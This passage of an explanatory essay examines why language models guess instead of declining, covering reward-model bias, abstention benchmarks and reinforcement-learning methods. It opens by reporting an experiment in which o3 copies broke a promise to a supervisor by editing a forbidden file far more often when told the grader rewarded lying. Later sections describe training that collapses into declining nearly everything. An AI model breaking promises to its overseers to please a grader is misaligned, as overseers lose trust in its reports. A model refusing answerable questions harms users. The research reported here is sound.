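Some evidence also suggests that trained models are sensitive to what they have learned about their graders. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained one copy of a late version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, and another copy on documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise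 a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. The experiment tested promise-breaking rather than guessing, but the large difference makes it more plausible that a model could carry habits learned from graded tests into ordinary use.

### What raters prefer

Training on human preferences may also lead models to guess, and could do so even if every leaderboard rewarded declining to answer. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

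*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the wording of replies that human raters had chosen or rejected. Raters chose plain statements 9% more often than statements with a phrase such as "I'm certain", but they disliked hedging, and reward models also gave hedged replies lower scores. Chatbots trained on human feedback used more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it, while models without that training did the opposite. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, also interprets the reward results as a sign that the preference data is biased against uncertainty.

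Favoring plain answers over hedged ones could be reasonable if the plain answers were usually right, so the important comparison is between hedged and plain wrong answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the reply.

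*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a competent reward model should rank answers, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. Every reward model in the study significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. The researchers' correction method reduced this bias in all of them, which suggests that developers don't have to accept it.

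These studies are good evidence that preference training makes chatbots sound too sure. They are weaker evidence about how it affects declining to answer, because nearly all of them compare hedged answers with unhedged ones, not with "I don't know". A rater who dislikes "I think it's 1987" probably dislikes "I don't know" even more, but that is a guess.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, only models associations between tokens. It must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding one. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not knowledge. On their view, a model that learns to write "I don't know" has learned another pattern but has no grounds for deciding when to use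 it. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external system that checks claims and blocks those it can't validate, and report that it prevented every false answer on their controlled datasets.

Declining to answer is a sequence of tokens like any other response. To abstain usefully, a model only needs to produce "I don't know" more often when its answer would have been wrong. Models can do this to some extent, as GPT-4o did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

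The objection is stronger as a warning about unfamiliar questions. Learned declining may not carry over to questions unlike those in training, whereas an external check doesn't depend on what the model has learned. But the check needs access to the correct answer, which isn't available for an unpublished birthday.

The incentive account is compatible with Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name wrongly switches off the "can't answer" features, though this too is sometimes treated as a rival explanation. The misfire helps explain which questions a model gets wrong, while incentives might explain why training left the features so easy to switch off.

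### Models that decline anyway

Some models now often decline to answer, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the incentive account. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 both left many SimpleQA questions unanswered, although most leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on that test than the older o4-mini. These outcomes would be unexpected if accuracy scores controlled what developers do.

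Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. They could reply that developers face several pressures besides accuracy scores, including worry about users who catch their chatbots inventing things. Some developers have begun to publish other measures. For instance, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

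That reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from why models guess to why they don't decline even more often, and the size of that effect is unknown. To measure it, a developer could train several versions of a model, pick one by accuracy and another by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often each guesses. Kalai and colleagues' experiment on stating the penalty in the question doesn't measure this effect, because it tests whether a filter would look attractive under different scoring. Until someone runs the comparison, it seems safest to treat leaderboards as a real obstacle to declining and the rewards used in training as the more direct cause of guessing.

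## Tests in which a model may decline

Right-or-wrong marking counts a blank answer as wrong, but some tests record the two separately. Most of these tests use questions that have an answer the model may not know, while others use questions that nobody could answer as written. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and o4-mini guessed at nearly all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes its three grades, which a language model assigns by comparing each reply with a reference answer. For example, the answer to the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup is Wout Weghorst.

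| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the full answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the answer in any way, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | The reply doesn't give the full answer and doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

A wrong claim is graded incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, a reply is incorrect if it names Weghorst and adds that the model thinks van Dijk scored too but isn't sure. A reply that tells the user to look the answer up online counts as not attempted, even though the model never admits that it doesn't know, so the abstention rate on this test can include vague replies. Moon used the same grading instructions on small open models and found that nearly 8% of replies counted as not attempted but showed no sign of declining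 in the first sentence, compared with about 13% that declined openly.

OpenAI built SimpleQA by having two people answer each question independently and keeping only the questions on which they agreed. Most questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so error rates on the test are probably higher than in ordinary use.

A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI used the results to estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Faulty questions have little effect on accuracy but can lower scores a lot when the penalty for wrong answers is high. A model that knew every true answer but was marked wrong on that 3% would get 97 points per 100 questions at *L* = 0 and only 70 at *L* = 9.

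### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a larger test of the same kind, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

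This test has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

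100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

This is the average score per 100 questions at *L* = 1, with partially correct answers counted as blanks. A program that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", which is

*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This can differ greatly from selective error, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse.

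Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Out of 100 questions, it gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones (26% of the 84 it didn't get right), so 58% of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong. Grok 4 had a much higher hallucination rate, 64%, but it got 39 questions right and about 39 wrong, so only half of its answers were wrong and they were less likely to mislead a user.

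The Index and the accuracy are enough to work out the other figures, because accuracy minus the Index is the share of wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the Index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, so it got about 53% right and 40% wrong. The table compares it with four models from the launch. It omits partially correct answers and gives every figure except the Index as a percentage.

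| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | 58 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81 | 56 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 85 | 43 | 13 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest hallucination rate in the table but the smallest share of wrong answers. It answered more questions correctly than the other models and almost always guessed on the rest instead of declining.

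A model can also get a very low rate by knowing little and declining nearly everything. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The rate is useful for comparing how two models behave when they don't know the answer, but it can't show which one is safer to rely on.

Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third on the Index, with 20. Together, these scores imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Index with 33.

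### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an Index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (between 51% and 63%, because the published figures are rounded), but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong.

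Artificial Analysis published the hallucination rate, *H*, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*) and for the other three models below in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). A model scores above 0 only when its accuracy is above *LH*/(1 + *LH*). The last two columns give this threshold.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy needed at *L* = 1 | Accuracy needed at *L* = 9 |
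|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 37% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 4% | 26% |

At *L* = 1, even a model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra can score well if it knows enough. Suppose Astra got 75% of questions right and Gemini 4 Argon got 50%. Astra would score 60 and Argon 48. At *L* = 9, Astra would score −58 and Argon 32. Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29 at *L* = 9, which is worse than declining every question, but it might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

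The rate also depends on the effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. A developer who chose the most accurate setting might get a model that guesses more.

From these figures, Anthropic and Google appear to have reduced errors in different ways. Claude 4.1 Opus got about 31% of questions wrong in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 12% wrong a year later on a harder set. The older model's hallucination rate was about 49%, so the newer one is no more likely to decline when it lacks the answer. Nearly all of Anthropic's improvement came from greater knowledge. The hallucination rate of Google's flagship models fell from about 85% to 11% or less in the same period, so they now mostly decline when they lack the answer.

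The first route is good evidence for the view that better models will solve most of the problem, at least where a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer gains. Where the penalty for errors is high, greater knowledge has not been enough to solve it.

### Open rubrics

Neither test includes a numerical penalty in each question. Kalai and colleagues did so in their open-rubric experiment, in which they added the scoring rules for correct, wrong and empty answers to every SimpleQA question. They used penalties of *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9, expressed as partial credit for abstaining. At *L* = 3, for instance, they told the model to abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right.

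One study tested four models with and without a filter that compares two answers to the same question and withholds both if they disagree. Both conditions used the same pairs of answers, so luckier answers in one condition can't explain a difference in results.

The table shows average scores per question, without the filter and then with it. In the two "unstated" columns, the models saw only the question.

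| Model | *L* = 0, unstated (plain accuracy) | *L* = 1, unstated | *L* = 0, stated | *L* = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

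The filter makes every model look worse on plain accuracy but better in the other three columns. Because the filter also helped at *L* = 3 and 9, Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such filters.

At *L* = 0, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 because the researchers changed the filter for this condition; withholding answers can never increase the number of correct ones. The rubric ruled out abstaining, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of leaving the question blank. The experiment therefore shows that a system that adapts to the rubric need not lose accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that the original filter no longer appears to reduce accuracy.

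The second column also shows that a penalty can make the filter worth using even when the models aren't told about the penalty. The main benefit of stating the penalty is that the models can respond to it. Without the filter, telling the models that *L* = 1 raised Grok 4's score by 20 points per 100 questions, GPT-5's by 13, Claude Opus 4.5's by 7 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 3. The filter then added less. It raised Grok 4's score by 19 points when the penalty was unstated but by only 4 when it was stated.

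Claude Opus 4.5 changed most under the rubric with an instruction to guess, where its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. It had previously left about a third of the questions blank. If its other answers stayed the same, about 27% of the extra guesses were right, so leaving those questions blank was the better choice at any penalty for a wrong answer above about 0.4.

Without the filter, none of the models adapted enough to avoid negative scores at *L* = 3 and 9. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the prompt told it to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

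Open rubrics are also somewhat artificial, since users seldom state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test could hide the penalty and vary it by subject, which would measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. There is no agreement on what those penalties should be.

### Following the rule or following the wording?

A model that declines more under an open rubric may be reacting only to the word "abstain". Moon designed an experiment to separate that reaction from following the threshold. A single line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" greatly changed how often small open models declined, while the size of the threshold had almost no effect. The pattern extends to somewhat larger models, and the table shows the percentage of questions that each of six declined.

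| Model | No extra line, threshold 50% | No extra line, threshold 90% | "I abstain" line, threshold 50% | "I abstain" line, threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 53 | 59 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |

Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold's value. With the threshold at 75%, the average abstention rate was 35% under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. It was 55% when the prompt permitted declining but set no threshold. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance whether they described the rubric as an error penalty or as partial credit, so frontier models may be less sensitive to wording, but this was only a small check.

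Moon also used a test that doesn't require knowing a model's confidence. If a model's estimate of being right stays fixed, raising the threshold should never make it answer a question it had left blank. Without the extra line, the 12 main model versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% even lowered their average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. Stating a higher threshold may make a model more confident, which would explain some of these reversals, but the model would still be no more useful to someone who needs few errors.

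With the extra line, the models were much more consistent, but mostly because they declined almost every question. At a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of questions on average and scored about 5 points per 100 questions. A program that applied the same threshold to the models' rescaled confidence answered 46% and scored about 18. The program had an advantage, since Moon used graded answers from the same test to rescale the confidence. Even so, the models clearly declined many questions that were worth answering.

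The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment declined more often as the stated confidence threshold rose. When Moon tested four small models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none declined detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. The ability to follow a stated threshold may therefore come with scale or with better training, but Moon's study can't determine which because it tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. A test should at least report whether the abstention rate changes with the threshold.

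### Questions with no answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions with a single correct answer. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models decline questions that have no correct answer or leave out essential information. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept the suitable ones and added three of their own, for a total of 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They also included answerable questions, so that a model couldn't do well on every measure by always declining.

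Some researchers made their own datasets by removing information from standard mathematics and science questions. For example, a problem might state that a shop has 40 apples and sells 15, then ask how many are left. The altered version would keep only "How many apples are left?"

A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Errors by the judge may explain small differences in recall, but many differences were large. Some models had nearly perfect recall on a set of questions about things nobody knows, while recall on MediQ, a set of medical questions, fell to nearly zero. The MediQ result is among the more worrying ones, because a model that is missing a symptom or test result should clearly ask for it instead of answering.

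Larger models were hardly better, with average recall barely changing between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either, since more accurate models were better at spotting mathematics problems with missing information but worse at declining questions about events after their training ended.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, so each pair had the same architecture and original training data. Reasoning training made the models better at solving problems but reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which that training had concentrated.

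They also stopped one of the reasoning models, s1.1, after 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning made it more accurate, but its recall stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In some cases, s1.1 invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

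A third comparison looked at Tulu 3 across its stages of post-training. Learning from example responses and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewards solutions that a program can check, made abstention worse. This supports the idea that the reward, and not just the habit of writing long answers, weakens abstention.

The finding may not apply to every kind of declining. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Longer thinking may help a model detect that it can't recall a name, but not that a problem is missing a number needed to solve it.

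All these models are more than a year old. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. This suggests that part of the failure is a default developers can change, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can enable a model to reason about uncertainty.

### Flawed research mathematics

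Flaws that mathematicians introduce by accident are harder to find than the obvious gap left by deleting the facts from a school problem. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, paid for new problems, most of them from university mathematicians and students, and set aside 99 that reviewers had rejected as flawed. Some contradict themselves, some omit an assumption, and some have more than one answer. The researchers tested models on these and on 340 sound problems at graduate or research level.

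In Soohak, a reply to a flawed problem passes only if it points out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. A specific answer fails, as does a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics, so a bare "I don't know" should fail too. The test therefore measures whether a model can spot a flaw, which is harder than leaving the answer blank.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws spotted | Flaws spotted in at least one of three attempts |
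|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The first two columns of figures are averages over three attempts. None of the 11 models averaged 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5 came closest, although it solved fewer than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-235B solved nearly as many sound problems as GLM-5 but spotted almost no flaws. With only 99 flawed problems, gaps of two or three points mean little, but the gap between GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B on those problems is far too large to be chance.

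The last column shows that the models were inconsistent. GLM-5 spotted 73.7% of the flaws at least once in three attempts, so it often missed a flaw in one attempt that it found in another. A developer could catch more flaws by running a model several times and taking any objection seriously, but this would also increase false alarms on sound problems.

Son and colleagues therefore also rank the models by their average score across the flawed problems, the research-level problems and a set of easier ones. GPT-5 comes first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which leads when the flawed problems are left out.

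More reasoning helped models solve problems but not detect flaws. With greater reasoning effort and a higher limit on reasoning length, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of sound problems in at least one of three attempts, up from 18.5%. The share of flaws it detected fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance. Qwen3 models also solved steadily more sound problems as their size increased up to 32 billion parameters, while their results on flawed problems rose and fell. AbstentionBench reported a larger decline in detection, but better solving did not reliably bring better detection in either study.

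### Why solving and spotting flaws come apart

A solver can answer a flawed problem without noticing the flaw, because solving takes only one route to an answer, while finding the flaw may require looking for a second answer or checking a condition that the solution never used. For example, if a problem asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8, anyone can add the sides and get 15, but no such triangle exists, because the two short sides together are shorter than the long one. If a problem asks for the perimeter of a rectangle with whole-number sides and an area of 12, a solver who thinks of 3 by 4 gets 14 and has no reason to notice that 2 by 6 gives 16.

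Training widens this difference. A program can reward a model for reaching the reference answer, but a defective problem has no reference answer, so developers usually leave such problems out of training. A model that fills a gap in a loosely worded but sound problem with a sensible assumption will often be rewarded, but the same habit produces a confident wrong answer when the problem lacks necessary information. This explanation fits the finding in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that training on some unanswerable problems restored much of the lost tendency to refuse.

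A filter that looks for disagreement between answers won't help if the model fills the gap in the same way every time.

A model may also have learned that flawed questions are rare. Suppose a detector flags half of all flawed questions and 2% of sound ones. If 1% of questions are flawed, then out of 10,000 questions it will flag 50 flawed ones and 198 sound ones, so about four in five flags will be mistakes. If 20% are flawed, 86% of its flags will be right. Ignoring a suspected flaw can therefore be sensible on an ordinary exam. Users who write their own questions probably leave out details far more often than examiners do, so ignoring suspected flaws would cause many more errors on their questions.

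This doesn't mean that developers should trade solving ability for better detection. GPT-OSS-120B's extra reasoning gained about 11 points on sound problems and lost 5 on flawed ones. If we take these results at face value, count a spotted flaw as a right answer, and assume that every failure is a wrong answer, the extra reasoning improves the total score unless more than about 69% of the problems are flawed. The error penalty doesn't change that figure, because it applies equally to both kinds of failure.

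## Training a model to decline

Developers first taught models to decline by example. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a strict version as a baseline, replacing an answer only if the model got the question wrong in all 256 attempts.

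These labels go out of date because they describe what one version of the model could answer. If training teaches the model a missing fact, the label for that fact is still "I don't know". When Wei and colleagues added such labels to their own method, its average score at *L* = 1 fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points per 100 questions. They think the score fell because the labels were out of date.

R-Tuning can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues used it to train a model on factual questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of these problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. It had apparently learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question, whether or not it could answer them.

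### Choosing three rewards

*Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for its own replies, so nobody has to label in advance what the model knows. But if the rewards only distinguish right answers from everything else, the model learns to guess. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, it soon hardly ever declined. The usual remedy is to add a third reward level for declining to answer.

Let the rewards for a right, an empty and a wrong answer be *R*, *E* and *W*. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, so answering is better than declining when

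*p* > (*E* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer, it maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Some researchers instead fix the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, *E*, which makes the threshold (1 + *E*)/2.

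Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values of *E* on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 (2B) and Qwen3 (4B), on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The last two columns give the percentages of right, wrong and empty answers.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Granite | Qwen3 |
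|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches what the rule predicts. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and neither model had a reason to decline.

Granite declined every question in the last row, which may be partly sensible. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, each answer would have a 47% chance of being right, and declining every question would be the best policy at a threshold of 65%. But it could separate them to some extent. With a reward of 0, it answered about 21 questions and got 15 right, or 71%, so a few answers were probably still worth giving.

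Training wasn't always better than offering the option to abstain. The original Qwen3, with "I don't know" added to the list of choices, got 65% right and 27% wrong, which is 38 points per 100 questions at *L* = 1. The version trained with a reward of 0, which corresponds to that penalty, scored 29. At a penalty of about 1.9, which corresponds to a reward of 0.3, the version trained with that reward scored 29 and the original scored 15. With so few test questions, only the larger differences mean much.

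Jha and colleagues had a different problem with open-ended mathematics, where Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of questions before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model produces, so there were almost no "I don't know" replies to reward, and the trained model never declined. The researchers therefore first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the questions, but got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the version that never declined. Starting from R-Tuning's labels did worse still. The researchers suspect that this first stage taught the model to decline so often (about 60% of the time) that reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

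### How training collapses into silence

Many of these experiments use *group-relative* training, most often an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the reply's *advantage*. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

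Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an empty one and −1 for a wrong one. Seven attempts are wrong and one is empty.

1. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.
2. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, and the empty one has an advantage of +2.65.
3. The only positive signal therefore goes to "I don't know", which becomes more likely.
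4. When all eight replies are eventually empty, their rewards are equal, every advantage is 0, and the question has no further effect.

That is a good result for this question, but the same network handles every question, so training it to decline hard ones can make it decline easy ones too. A group with seven right answers and one empty one counteracts this just as strongly, by giving the empty answer an advantage of −2.65. This effect stops once the model declines nearly everything, because the groups for easy questions then contain no right answers to reward.

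Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove for a simplified model that training can collapse until the model stops answering. Their proof requires that answering every training question would lose points on average, that the questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and that the model can decline during training. The average reward rises toward 0 as this happens, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

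Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which ought to prevent this. Che and colleagues show why it may not. If *a* is the probability of answering, the effects of both the reward and the penalty contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. When the model rarely answers, both effects are therefore too weak to change its behavior.

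The researchers tested this on trivia questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each reply had to begin with either an answer token or a refusal token, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell equally fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

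Dividing by the standard deviation creates a further problem, because it can erase the penalty. Suppose seven replies are empty and one is wrong. The wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 whether *L* is 1 or 100, since the standard deviation grows in proportion to *L*. A right answer in its place would have +2.65. The average push toward answering is therefore

2.65*p* − 2.65(1 − *p*) = 2.65(2*p* − 1),

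which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. A developer who set *L* = 9 would want the model to decline anything below 90%, but a model that rarely answers would learn to answer everything above 50%. The same algorithm can thus produce too much silence on some questions and too many guesses on others.

Che and colleagues chose their training questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and they tested only one family of models, so their results don't show how often collapse happens in practice. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, saw both a recovery and a permanent collapse. They trained Qwen3 (1.7B) on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while it kept declining more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty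 of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

### Training runs that avoided collapse

TruthRL gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 (8B) on factual questions from the CRAG test, with retrieved documents. The original model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. After training, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong and declined the rest. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model declined 84.5%, while some models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrong.

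They also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for an empty answer and concluded that 0 was best. But they scored all three versions at *L* = 1, the penalty that corresponds to a reward of 0. At *L* = 3, which corresponds to a reward of 0.5, the version trained with 0.5 scores about 3 points per 100 questions and the version trained with 0 scores about −2. The experiment is better evidence for matching the reward to the intended penalty than for always using 0.

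Mohamadi and colleagues call their method *reinforced hesitation*. It keeps the reward for an empty answer at 0 and varies the penalty. They trained versions of Qwen3.5 (4B) on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The table gives results on 2,538 test problems, with the scores for two penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Empty | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 10 |
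|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Of these three models, the one trained with each penalty scored best under that penalty. The model in the third row gives 24.7 fewer right answers than the one in the second row, and 3.5 fewer wrong ones, so about 88% of the answers lost were right. That is below the 91% threshold for *L* = 10, which makes giving them up barely worthwhile and suggests that the model had learned something close to the rule.

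Fixed rewards treat every wrong answer alike and every empty answer alike. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for both. A right answer starts from 1 and a wrong one from −1, and each loses half the squared gap between the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer earns −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.01 at 10%.

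The reward for an empty answer depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The method uses them to estimate the probability that the model answers the question correctly less than half the time. If one of seven other attempts is right, this probability is about 96%, and the empty answer earns +0.46. If six are right, it earns −0.46. Unlike R-Tuning's labels, this estimate changes as the model does, because it comes from the current group of replies. If every reply is empty, though, the model still has nothing to learn from.

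Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions. With Qwen2.5 (7B), CalibraRL raised the average share of right answers from 38% to 40% and lowered the share of wrong ones from 23% to 19%. With Llama 3 (8B), it lowered wrong answers from 20% to 14% but also lowered right ones from 42% to 36%. These two changes cancel out at *L* = 1, so they are worthwhile only at higher penalties. Removing either of the new reward terms made the average results only slightly worse, so neither seems essential.

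### Rewarding an honest percentage

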